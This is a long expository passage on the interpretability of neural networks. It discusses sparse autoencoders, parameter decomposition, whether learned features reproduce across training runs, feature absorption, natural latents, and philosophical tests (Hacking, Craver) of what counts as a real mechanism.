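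$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2}{4} - \frac{(x-y)^2}{4}$$

One idea was that the MLP multiplies two numbers by squaring half their sum and subtracting the square of half their difference. With 3 and 5, this gives 16 − 1 = 15. The idea was attractive because ReLU neurons can approximate the squaring function with a few straight pieces. Later work found that the MLP instead approximates a trigonometric integral, with each neuron contributing roughly what a thin strip contributes to the area under a curve.

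The sines and cosines were the same in all three accounts. Someone with a complete list of them would know what the network represents about its inputs, but could still be wrong about how it multiplies. The strips would be hard to find by looking for features, because no single strip represents a fact about the two numbers that a person would want to state.

A dictionary can also describe the results of a calculation while dividing it up in the wrong way. Suppose a network takes pictures of objects in three colours and three shapes as input, and its next layer reads colour and shape separately. A dictionary could have six latents, three for colours and three for shapes, with two active on each picture, or nine latents, one for each combination, with one active. At 22 bits per active latent, the six-latent dictionary uses 44 bits per picture and the nine-latent dictionary uses 22. The three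 extra entries take 18,432 bits, so the nine-latent dictionary gives the shorter description after 838 pictures, even though the network does not use combinations. A code designed for these particular pictures would need 3.17 bits to identify the combination with either dictionary, so the two would tie, and counting bits would still not show which dictionary matches what the network uses.

The nine latents would still be useful. Software testers often divide inputs into classes that a program should treat alike, then test one input from each class. A researcher who knows that a network behaves differently on red cubes and blue cubes can do the same. But the network may not treat a green cube as the list of combinations suggests.

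### The case against the strong feature hypothesis

The strong feature hypothesis claims that every variable a network computes with is a direction in activation space, and that each of these directions has a simple meaning that people can understand by itself. The prediction that a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe a model depends on both claims. Much of the case against the hypothesis comes from a researcher who was working on SAEs at the time. The researcher accepted that networks represent many things as directions but disputed that they represent everything that way.

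A catalogue could leave out variables that make no sense in isolation. Many computer programs use a counter to track how many times they have repeated a step. The counter is essential to the program, but it does not correspond to anything in the input or the output. If a network had such a variable, researchers who label latents by looking at the texts that activate them would probably not understand it. The critic also doubted that many everyday concepts are simple in the required sense. It is unclear, for example, whether "dog" is one concept or a combination of concepts for different breeds.

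The deeper objection comes from Dennett, who argued elsewhere that a system can know something without containing a representation of it. A chess program must take account of how knights move. It could look up a stored rule, but something then has to apply that rule, and if applying it always required another stored rule, the process would never end. At some point the system must be built to behave correctly without consulting a rule. Dennett calls such knowledge tacit. Similarly, a program that searches 200 moves ahead may choose a move because it leads to better positions on average. The program represents the chosen move, but it may not represent the reason anywhere.

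If this is right about language models, some facts about what a model knows or aims at are not in any list of directions. Saying that a model has an Arabic feature would also be a poor explanation of how it recognises Arabic, because it leaves out how the model computes the feature.

One reader of this critique argued that there is good reason to expect directions in at least some cases. When a network has to make a yes-or-no decision with a flat boundary, exactly one direction is perpendicular to the boundary, and if the network also needs to combine that property freely with others, it helps to give each property its own part of the space. Another reader replied that present methods can't distinguish between the hypothesis being false and its being true of features that people cannot interpret. The critic answered that a structure that clearly plays a role in the network's computation,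 but does not break down into independent directions, would count against the hypothesis, and regarded multidimensional features as an example. A defender could widen the definition of a feature to include circles and blocks, but the critic thought that this kind of change makes the hypothesis harder to refute by making it vaguer.

Another reply draws on physics. Chip designers talk about "holes", places where an electron is missing, as if they were particles, and no one considers this a flaw in their theories. This is a good defence of useful descriptions, but it supports pattern realism rather than the strong feature hypothesis, because no one claims that a list of holes completely describes a chip.

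The critic later wrote that the original argument should have been stated more confidently, and that SAEs have proved more useful for exploring models than for finding their true variables. Pattern realists have little reason to object. Component realists must either find the units of computation another way or show that the tacit part of what networks do is small.

### Writing the weights as a sum

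Another approach is to leave the activations alone and divide up the weights. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat all the weights of a network as one long vector $\theta$ and write it as a sum of parameter components:

$$\theta = P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_C$$

A component might store the fact that the sky is blue, and it could involve neurons spread across several layers. Removing it should not change the network's output on text about something else.

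Any vector can be written as a sum of other vectors in infinitely many ways, so Braun and colleagues add two conditions. As few components as possible should be necessary on any input, and each component should be simple, involving few directions in few layers. They present the conditions as a way to find the shortest description of the mechanisms the network uses on each input.

The network that stores three features in two dimensions shows how this works. Its weights form the matrix

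$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac{1}{2} & -\tfrac{1}{2} \\ 0 & \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2} & -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2} \end{pmatrix}$$

One can split the matrix by rows, into one component for each of the two neurons, or by columns, into one for each of the three features. If only the second feature is present, the network needs both rows but only one column. Removing the other two columns changes the read-out from −0.5, 1, −0.5 to 0, 1, 0, but ReLU turns both into 0, 1, 0. The columns are therefore the better decomposition, even though there are more columns than dimensions.

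Braun and colleagues' method found this decomposition in small models of superposition, in a model that computes more non-linear functions than it has neurons, and in one that spreads each function over several layers. The researchers knew the right answer in advance in each case, and the method recovered it with small errors. But every component was as large as the whole network, so the method required far too much computation for large models. It also worked only if the researchers had guessed quite accurately how many components each input needs.

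Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, removed these two obstacles. They split each weight matrix into subcomponents of the form $uv^{\top}$, where $u$ and $v$ are vectors. Given an activation $x$, a subcomponent reads how far $x$ extends along $v$ and writes that amount along $u$. A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is on each input, from 0 to 1. During training, the method shrinks the unimportant subcomponents by random amounts and penalizes any change in the output. The method recovered the earlier toy models and two harder ones. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) similarly describes each component by the direction it reads, the direction it writes and the contexts in which it matters. This approach brings back features in activation space, as what the weights read and write.

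### A language model in 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a stricter version to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They required the output to stay the same after removing any combination of unimportant subcomponents, wholly or partly, because two subcomponents can cancel each other out. Removing both would then leave the output unchanged, which might suggest that neither matters, but removing only one would change it. They couldn't test every combination, so they trained the decomposition partly against an adversary that searched for the most damaging one.

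The result had about 10,000 subcomponents in use, of which 205 on average mattered at each token. Many seemed to have clear roles. In the attention layers, subcomponents typically spanned several heads, which is some evidence against the view that heads are the natural parts of a transformer.

The accuracy is harder to judge. With all its subcomponents, the decomposed model predicted text as well as the original had after 82% of its training. With only the important ones, it did as well as the original had after about 8% to 12%. The corresponding figure for GPT-4 with an SAE in one layer was 10%. A similar figure is a respectable result for a decomposition of nearly the whole model, but GPT-4 is vastly larger, so the two cases may not be comparable. Bushnaq and colleagues also found that the decomposition balanced sparsity and accuracy better than some activation-based methods, but it had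 no clear advantage when they trained and tested all the methods on the same objectives.

The adversary also defeated the decomposition by finding sets of supposedly unimportant subcomponents whose removal ruins the output. After 20 steps of searching, it changed the model's predictions by 0.83 on a standard measure that is zero when nothing changes, and after 320 steps by 40.2. Bushnaq and colleagues expect to do better with improved training, but they don't think complete resistance is the right goal. Many inactive circuits each contribute a little noise, and an adversary can make the noise add up. In their view, the inactive circuits are slightly involved in the calculation, and a description that leaves them out is mostly faithful and much shorter.

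### Why a short record is not a short mechanism

SAEs and parameter decomposition are both justified by description length, but they shorten different descriptions. An SAE shortens the description of a layer's activations on a set of texts. Parameter decomposition is meant to shorten the description of which weights produced the output, and researchers test this by running the network without the other weights. A feature can therefore help shorten one description without shortening the other.

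Suppose a layer carries information about the colour of an object, and nothing later in the network uses it. A latent for colour would shorten the record of every picture, because colour affects the numbers in the layer, but it would not help explain the output. Conversely, a mechanism can be part of the network but be used too rarely for its latent to shorten the description. In the example with 768 dimensions, listing a latent takes 6,144 bits. If it saves 100 bits each time it is active, it has to be active on at least 62 tokens to shorten the description overall. A latent for a mechanism that handles an obscure word would not do so if the word occurred only ten times in the record, although the weights contain the mechanism however often the word occurs.

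Parameter decomposition does not obviously shorten the description of a network's weights. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed matrices that contain about 28 million numbers. Each subcomponent takes 1,536 or 3,840 numbers to write down, depending on the matrix, so 10,000 of them take between 15 and 38 million. The description is much shorter for a single token, which uses 205 subcomponents, or at most 0.8 million numbers. But identifying those 205 requires running the original network first, because the function that estimates importance takes the network's activations as input. The decomposition makes it easier to say what the network did on a particular text, but a person could not use it to predict the output without first doing the network's computation.

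This kind of test suits component realism better than the record of activations does, because it depends on what the weights do and not just on which activations tend to occur. Bushnaq and colleagues still have to assume that a typical network doesn't use all its mechanisms equally on every input, since otherwise it would have no separable parts to find. They say that components meeting all their conditions would be strong candidates for the network's true mechanisms, but add in a footnote that this requires accepting that such mechanisms exist outside toy models. If they don't, the training procedure will still produce a list of components, and the main sign of the problem will be that the output changes when someone removes components that supposedly don't matter.

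## Whether the same features are found again

Component realists expect a second sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find the same directions as the first, because a part of a network should be there regardless of which SAE is used. Researchers have tested this by changing the random starting values for training, the size of the dictionary, the training text, or the network itself.

If SAEs with different random starts learned the same latents, the latents would not depend on the random start, though they could still depend on the method. If larger dictionaries kept the latents of smaller ones and added new ones, researchers would have reason to think that there is a single list of features and that larger dictionaries recover more of it. If SAEs trained on different texts learned the same latents, that would suggest that the latents reflect the network more than a particular sample of its activations.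 Finding the same feature in separately trained networks would show that it is not an accident of one network. Component realism does not require this, since two networks can have different parts, just as two engines can.

### How researchers match latents

Two dictionaries can contain the same latents in a different order, so researchers first have to pair up the latents. They usually compare the latents' directions by cosine similarity, which is the dot product after scaling both directions to length 1. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. One method pairs each latent with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary. Another, the Hungarian algorithm, finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tried both methods in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* and found that the sets of matched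 latents overlapped by about 98%.

Most of these studies count a similarity of 0.7 or more as a match. Such a match is unlikely to be a coincidence, because two random directions in a 768-dimensional space typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero. But matching latents can still differ considerably. At a similarity of 0.7, two directions are about 46 degrees apart, and only 49% of the squared length of one lies along the other. Gerasimov and colleagues found, as one would expect, that fewer latents recur when the threshold is higher.

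### Different random starts

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to changing the seed, the number that sets the random choices in training, even though this also changed which texts the SAE saw. Other early work on GPT-2 found that SAEs trained with different seeds shared more than 90% of their latents.

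Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, got a very different result with newer SAEs and larger dictionaries. They trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both were trained on the same eight billion tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched those of the same latent in the other SAE. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, shared 30%.

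Adding more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no match in the other eight. Some unmatched latents had clear meanings. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could predict quite accurately from that description where the latent would be active. Its assigned partner in the other SAE was active on short groups of characters inside longer words. A researcher who trained only that other SAE might never have learned of the Supreme Court latent.

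Gerasimov and colleagues studied the same problem with 96 SAEs on a layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, perhaps partly because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions. They also used a different network and smaller dictionaries. About 52% of latents recurred in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the share that almost never recurred, but that share levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens.

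The latents that recurred, called stable latents, contributed more to the SAE's reconstruction than the unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues compared removing a set of stable latents from the reconstruction with removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable latents were active about 40% as often, so removing four times as many should have more than made up for the difference in activity. Removing the stable latents still did much more damage, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions when it ran on that reconstruction. Descriptions of unstable latents often mentioned fragments of words, while stable latents more often tracked phrases or grammatical roles. GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups from their descriptions alone with 88% accuracy.

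This is good evidence that half of the dictionary did not arise by luck alone. The unstable latents are not simply noise either, because Gerasimov and colleagues found that those of one SAE span roughly the same region of activation space as those of another, even though the individual directions differ. Each SAE may have learned a different set of directions that spans this region. The researchers reproduced this effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the hundred true features pointed in unrelated directions, and SAEs with different seeds found these almost every time. The other twenty lay in a single plane, and the corresponding latents recurred only about a quarter of the time.

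The region in GPT-2 is much less compact than a plane. By Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, the unstable latents spread over the equivalent of about 450 to 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for the stable ones. A region that takes up more than half the space is easier to find again than a plane would be. Gerasimov and colleagues also say their experiment does not prove that every unstable latent has this origin.

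### Making dictionaries agree

Stability depends heavily on the type of SAE. The older type uses ReLU and a sparsity penalty. A TopK SAE instead keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents and sets the rest to zero, and a JumpReLU SAE drops every latent below a threshold that it learns for that latent. Gerasimov and colleagues compared them on the same layer of GPT-2:

| Type of SAE | Latents active per token | Variance accounted for | Nearly always recur | Almost never recur |
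|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most accurate SAE in this comparison is the least stable. The more stable dictionary leaves out more of the activation, so a component realist cannot trust it just because it is more stable.

Gerasimov and colleagues also tried to get stability without that loss. They pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, built a new dictionary of the usual size from the latents that recurred most often, and trained it briefly. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE, but the training moved some latents back towards less stable directions, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

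Other researchers have tried to make dictionaries more consistent by changing how they are trained. Gerasimov and colleagues cite three such attempts. Fel and colleagues (2025) tied dictionary directions to points in the data, Sophie Wang and colleagues (2025) made the latents follow a fixed order of importance, and Cho and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on text the model itself had generated.

Agreement between dictionaries is evidence about the network only if the method allows them to disagree. A researcher could make any two dictionaries agree by giving them the same directions and not letting those directions change. A milder version of this happened with Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Other researchers had matched its latents between neighbouring layers with good results. Paulo and Belrose then learned from the Google DeepMind team that every SAE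 in the collection had started from the same seed, and they think the good matches probably depended on this.

### Larger dictionaries and the pieces of "Einstein"

Interpretability researchers once hoped that a large enough SAE would find a unique and complete list of units that do not break down further. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call these canonical units in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They tested whether SAEs find them, using eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 with dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 latents.

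Their first method, stitching, moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If adding a latent makes the reconstruction more accurate, it carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If adding it makes the reconstruction worse, the combined SAE is probably representing something twice, and the added latent should replace an existing one. Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues used similarity as a guide. Latents whose similarity to their nearest neighbour in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 mostly carried new information.

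Of the 1,536 latents in the larger SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller SAE, which had 768 latents. One of these 657 was active on the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smaller SAE's average error was 3.29, against 2.70 otherwise. The larger SAE's error also rose, but only from 2.23 to 2.52. This fits what component realists expect, since the larger SAE supplied something the smaller one was missing.

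The remaining latents in the larger SAE fit the researchers' expectations less well. Some were narrower versions of a latent in the smaller SAE, as in ordinary feature splitting. Others resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents at once because they combined features it already had, like a latent for blue squares that replaces separate ones for blue things and squares.

To break such combinations into parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 entries and used about four of them to describe each latent. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's entries, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for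 guessing. The entries also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of similar size.

The pieces account for only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, so "Einstein" is not just the sum of its pieces. A network could represent Einstein as a single unit and still place him near other scientists, because much of what follows "Einstein" in a text also follows "Bohr". Leask and colleagues showed that the direction can be split into meaningful pieces, but not that the network builds it from them.

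Even if the latent has pieces, it might still be real, just as a molecule made of atoms is a real part of a gas. The pieces would only cast doubt on the belief in a final list of indivisible units. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether such units exist, and they recommend choosing the dictionary size that suits the task.

### Absorption

Splitting can be harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports an SAE with separate latents for words that begin with a capital "L" and a small "l". Using both latents covers all the words that begin with that letter. Absorption, as in the "e" latent that misses "elephant", is more troublesome because the general latent's label doesn't show its exceptions.

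A toy example shows why training produces this. Chanin and colleagues gave an SAE artificial activations in which a broad feature was present on 25% of inputs and a narrow one on 5%. When the features occurred independently, the SAE found both perfectly. They then made the narrow feature occur only together with the broad one, as "short" occurs only where there is a word that begins with "S". Suppose both features have strength 1 and directions at right angles. The obvious dictionary has one latent for each feature, and its average sparsity penalty, leaving out the constant $\lambda$, is

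$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 1 = 0.30$$

The SAE can also point the narrow latent along the sum of the two directions, which has length $\sqrt{2}$, and switch off the broad latent whenever the narrow one is active. The broad latent is then active on only 20% of inputs, and the penalty is

$$0.20 \times 1 + 0.05 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 0.27$$

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly, so training favors the one with the lower penalty. The SAE in the experiment did learn to absorb the broad feature. A correct list of features existed in this case, but the SAE missed it because a different list had a lower training loss.

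Chanin and colleagues traced a real example in Gemma 2 2B. One latent was active on most words beginning with "S" but not on "short". They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses labelled examples to find the direction for an initial "S". A separate latent for "short" extended only about a fifth as far in this direction as the main "S" latent, but it was about five times as strongly active, so it supplied about as much of the "S" information. When the model was asked for the word's first letter, removing the "short" latent sharply reduced its preference for "S". Removing that latent had no significant effect if the researchers had already taken out its "S" component.

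Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in larger or sparser SAEs. The count is probably too low, since it includes only cases where the main latents are completely inactive and a single latent activates in their place.

Absorption does not seem to explain most of the disagreement between seeds. Paulo and Belrose found less agreement when more latents were active at once, but absorption is rarer under those conditions. Absorption does mean, however, that agreement is not enough to show that a latent is what it appears to be. Two SAEs could both leave "short" out of their "S" latents because doing so lowers the same penalty in each. The latents would match well but have the same misleading gap.

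### Other texts and other networks

An SAE cannot learn a latent for something that never occurs in its training text. Choosing a different sample of text could also change latents that both samples could have supported. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares samples that differ in size by a factor of up to 100. According to its subtitle, functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features. Two SAEs can perform about equally well on the usual tests without containing the same latents.

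Comparing separately trained networks is harder, because directions in one network's activation space have no fixed relation to directions in another's, and the spaces may have different numbers of dimensions. Researchers can instead run both networks on the same text and check whether two latents are active on the same tokens. Within one network, matching latents by direction largely agrees with matching them by when they are active. Leask and colleagues found that, for similarities above 0.5, the similarity of two latents' directions accounts for 87% of the variation in how similarly they are active.

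Researchers can also train a single dictionary on several networks. The networks share its latents, but each latent has a separate direction in each network. If a latent's direction has almost no length in one network, the latent belongs mainly to the others. A shared dictionary makes the networks easy to compare, but its sparsity penalty can favor using one latent where two networks do slightly different things. A shared latent is therefore weaker evidence that two networks have the same feature than a latent found independently in both.

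Bricken and colleagues found similar features in separately trained small models. Junxuan Wang and colleagues (2025), cited by Gerasimov and colleagues, identified corresponding latents in language models with different architectures. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point to broader evidence that networks converge on similar internal representations, including the success of merging separate networks into one. But all these networks learned from human text or images. If two of them have a latent for Korean, it may only be because Korean text looks very different from English text.

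### Networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested how much of an SAE's apparent success depends on the network having learned anything. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread. They trained SAEs on both the original and random networks.

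To score the latents, the researchers had a language model describe each one from examples. They then gave the same model texts with certain tokens marked and had it predict, using only the description, whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the latent. For the largest Pythia model, latents from the trained and random networks had similar scores. In another control, the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so that even repeats of the same word had unrelated vectors. The scores then fell almost to chance.

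This suggests that much of the structure comes from the text. If an activation is $a\,d_1 + b\,d_2$, multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives $a\,Wd_1 + b\,Wd_2$, which changes the directions but not the strengths $a$ and $b$. Only a few words or properties are present in the text at a time, so a random network can preserve this sparsity and an SAE can find latents for them. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make their inputs look sparser. They cite Karvonen and colleagues (2024), who trained SAEs on models of chess games and found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. Unlike unusual words, useful chess concepts are not necessarily rare in the data.

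The two sets of latents did differ in kind. Those from random networks were mostly active on one or a few particular tokens at every depth, while those from trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. Among the smallest models, random networks also scored clearly worse than trained ones, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference in a one-layer model. Heap and colleagues claim only that high average scores do not prove that SAEs find something extra in a trained network.

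Stability across seeds is a better test in this respect. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of latents that recurred from seed to seed fell sharply, although automatic descriptions of the latents could still score well. The method and the text alone therefore do not explain the stability they found in the trained GPT-2. They ran this control on only one small model, and it does not settle whether latents that recur across different networks come from the text, since two random networks could easily both have a latent for the word "the". To settle that, researchers would need to compare how often latents match between two trained networks with how often they match between two random ones.

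In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized part of the SAE instead of the network. They either froze the encoder or the decoder at its random starting values, or kept the decoder's directions close to where they started, with a similarity of at least 0.8. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, these restricted SAEs scored close to fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for how well single latents track known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted changes to the model's output. High scores on these measures therefore cannot show that a fully trained SAE has found the right directions.

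### The argument from rival decompositions

Someone who holds the label view can argue from this that none of the decompositions describes real features, because the same activations have several equally good decompositions and nothing could make one of them the true one.

Several decompositions exist, but it is easy to overstate how much they differ. About half of the latents in Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs recur almost every time, and these matter most for the network's predictions. Much of the remaining difference may be in how the SAEs divide a region that they all find.

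It is less clear that the rival dictionaries are equally good. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but one recovered 43% of the true features and the others only 7% to 9%. SAEs that reconstruct activations equally well can therefore differ greatly in how many true features they recover. When the features were equally common, the best type recovered 99.9% of them, while another recovered 3 of the 3,200 and still reconstructed the activations reasonably well. Nobody has a list of true features for a real language model, so researchers may be unable to tell which of two dictionaries is more accurate, even if one of them is.

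The conclusion also depends on the assumption that real things can be divided up in only one way. A chessboard can be divided completely into eight rows or eight columns. Every row crosses every column, but nobody concludes from this that the rows don't exist. This reply is harder for a component realist to use. If each feature is supposed to have its own causal role, the realist must explain how two lists of features that cut across each other can both describe the causes of the same output.

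Pattern realists have less to explain, because Dennett let two observers profit from different patterns in the same data, and two dictionaries can both be real in the same way. They need not be equally good, however. Korznikov and colleagues' restricted SAEs accounted for 79% of the variance and the fully trained ones for 85%. If the errors are bell-shaped and spread evenly, correcting them to the same precision costs the restricted SAEs an extra

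$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{0.21}{0.15} \approx 0.24$$

bits per coordinate, or about 560 bits per token in a layer of 2,304 numbers. The difference in variance looks small, but it adds up to far more than the other scores would suggest. Dennett's test can therefore favour a trained dictionary over a largely random one. It would not help much with two SAEs that differ only in seed, because they usually compress about equally well.

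A different reply is that only what all good decompositions share is real. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make a related idea precise in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They call the set of all hypotheses that the available evidence cannot tell apart an equivalence class. Researchers can identify a quantity only if it is the same for every hypothesis in the class. If several dictionaries fit the evidence equally well, the latents that recur in all of them pass this test, and the region that the unstable latents span might too, but the individual unstable directions do not.

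The result depends heavily on which dictionaries count as good, because each one added to the comparison can only shrink what they all share. The latent for "make sure" would not survive a comparison with the SAE of 768 latents, but that SAE had too few latents to include it, so its absence there does not conflict with the dictionaries that have it. The reply also allows mistakes that all the dictionaries share, such as a failure to activate on "short" in every latent for "S".

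Joshi and colleagues treat identifiability as a limit on what evidence can recover, and the limit changes with the evidence. They do not say that only shared structure exists. In their example, one of two iron filings is magnetised, and people can tell which with a magnet but not by looking at the filings or weighing them. Similarly, two dictionaries might reconstruct activations equally well but differ in what happens when researchers intervene on their latents. If sentiment and topic always change together in the training examples, a method may recover only a mixture of them, although new examples could separate the two.

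### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell ask when one observer's concepts are guaranteed to translate into another's. They imagine two observers, Alice and Bob, who make exactly the same predictions about two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each explains the connection between the observations with a hidden variable, or latent. "Latent" has its ordinary statistical meaning here, so it need not come from an SAE.

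A latent $\Lambda$ satisfies mediation if the observations are independent once its value is known:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

For example, each roll of an unevenly weighted die helps predict the others, because it is evidence of how the die is weighted. Once someone knows the weighting exactly, one roll gives no further information about the next.

A latent satisfies redundancy if either observation is enough to work it out:

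$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

The colour of a bicycle is redundant in this sense across small patches of a photograph of it, provided each patch shows the colour. A natural latent satisfies both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Either of two well-separated portions of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one portion gives no further information about the other.

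The main theorem is that if Alice's latent is natural, she can calculate it from any latent of Bob's that satisfies mediation. Suppose two people each write down the result of the same coin toss and of a private toss. The shared toss is a natural latent. Bob might choose a latent with extra information, such as everything on the first person's note. That also satisfies mediation, and Alice can read the shared toss from it. In general, Bob's latent has to contain whatever information the observations share, and Alice's latent is part of that information.

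The converse of the theorem also holds. Bob can use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. If Alice wants a guarantee that covers both choices, she must be able to read her latent from each observation alone, which is the redundancy condition. If both observers have natural latents, each can work out the other's from their own. This makes the idea of shared structure mathematically precise, because a natural latent is contained in every explanation that accounts for the connection between the observations.

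Whether SAE latents meet the conditions depends on what the two observations are. Suppose they are the activations on two distant passages of the same document. A latent for Korean would nearly satisfy redundancy, because either passage reveals the language. It would fail mediation, because the passages probably also share a topic and an author. Combining it with latents for everything else the passages share would help with mediation, but many of those latents would be hard to infer from either passage alone. A latent for "short" fails redundancy, since the word may occur in only one passage. The SAE training loss does not reward either condition, so there is no general reason to expect its latents to be natural.

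Redundancy is still useful without mediation. If a latent can be read from both passages, the theorem implies that any complete account of what the passages have in common must determine the latent. This gives some reason to expect that broad latents, such as the one for Korean, can be recovered from any such account.

If the observations are instead the activations of two separate networks on the same text, a latent that appears in both satisfies redundancy. But the text satisfies mediation, because it fixes the activations of both networks. The theorem then implies that the text determines the latent, which is true of anything a network computes from the text. A latent for "the" that appeared in two random networks would also satisfy redundancy.

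Real observations rarely satisfy the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell allow a small error, measured as the bits of uncertainty that remain about the latent. In the coin example, if the second person records the shared toss wrongly 10% of the time, their note leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the result. For SAE latents, a small error in bits can be misleading. The stable latents in Gerasimov and colleagues' study were active on about 0.44% of tokens on average. There are only 0.04 bits of uncertainty about whether such a latent is active, so an error limit of 0.05 bits would count it as redundant even if the observations gave no information about it. A fair test has to measure what share of that uncertainty each observation removes.

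## What interventions show about circuits

Component realists claim that features and circuits have causal roles of their own. Researchers test this claim by ablation, patching and steering. Agreement between sparse autoencoders (SAEs) cannot establish it, because two SAEs can agree on a latent that the network does not use.

### Manipulation as evidence of existence

The philosopher Ian Hacking argued in *Representing and Intervening* (1983) that experimenters should believe in the things they can use to change something else. In his example, experimenters searched for particles with a fraction of an electron's charge using a tiny ball of niobium, whose charge they adjusted by spraying it with electrons or positrons. Hacking thought that using electrons this way gave a better reason to believe in them than the success of any theory about them, because people can keep using electrons while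 the theories change.

Steering looks like a similar case, since researchers turned up the Golden Gate Bridge latent and got the behaviour they expected. But Hacking's argument doesn't establish what they manipulated, since a teacher can also manipulate the average height of a class. Joshi and colleagues similarly limit what researchers can conclude from interventions on language models. If changing the activations at some layer makes a model refuse requests, researchers may conclude that changes there affect refusal under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found the mechanism of refusal or that it will work the same way on new kinds of request.

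### Craver's test for components

The philosopher of neuroscience Carl Craver proposed a stricter test in *Explaining the Brain* (2007). He wanted to separate the components of a mechanism from things that merely need to be in place for it to work. A rat with no heartbeat can't find its way through a maze, but the heart is not a component of the rat's spatial memory. According to Craver, what an item X does is a component of what a system S does if three conditions hold:

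1. X is a part of S.
2. Some intervention on what X does changes what S does.
3. Some intervention on what S does changes what X does.

He calls the last two conditions together mutual manipulability. For example, damaging a rat's hippocampus makes the rat worse at mazes, and having the rat run a maze changes the activity in its hippocampus.

In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook recommend that AI researchers borrow such methods from the life sciences. Researchers would break a capacity into smaller functions, assign each function to a part of the network, and test the assignment by experiment. Ablation and patching test Craver's second condition. To test the third, researchers can give the network the task and see whether the component becomes active.

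The first condition matters most for features, because Craver's test requires that X be a part but does not establish that it is. Attention heads easily meet this condition. A direction in the residual stream may not, and successful interventions on it would not make it a part.

Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive Relevance, Mutual Manipulability, and Fat-Handedness*, object to the third condition. On the usual account, an intervention on one thing shows that it affects another only if the intervention does not also change the second thing by a separate route. But if a system's behaviour consists of what its parts do, nobody can change the behaviour without also changing some of the parts. Completing a sentence consists of the activity of heads and neurons, so an intervention cannot change the completing first and the heads only as a result. Baumgartner and Gebharter call interventions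 on the behaviour "fat-handed" because they change several things at once.

Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021) replied that experimenters who seem to act on the whole really act on its input. When they put a rat in a maze, for example, its hippocampus becomes active after the rat sees the maze and before it turns. On this view, a component is a part on the causal path from the input to the behaviour. This definition suits neural networks well, because they have a definite input and output, and researchers can set the input to anything they like. But it is easy to meet, because nearly every attention head changes a little when the text changes and has at least a small effect on the output. Researchers therefore also have to ask how large the effects are.

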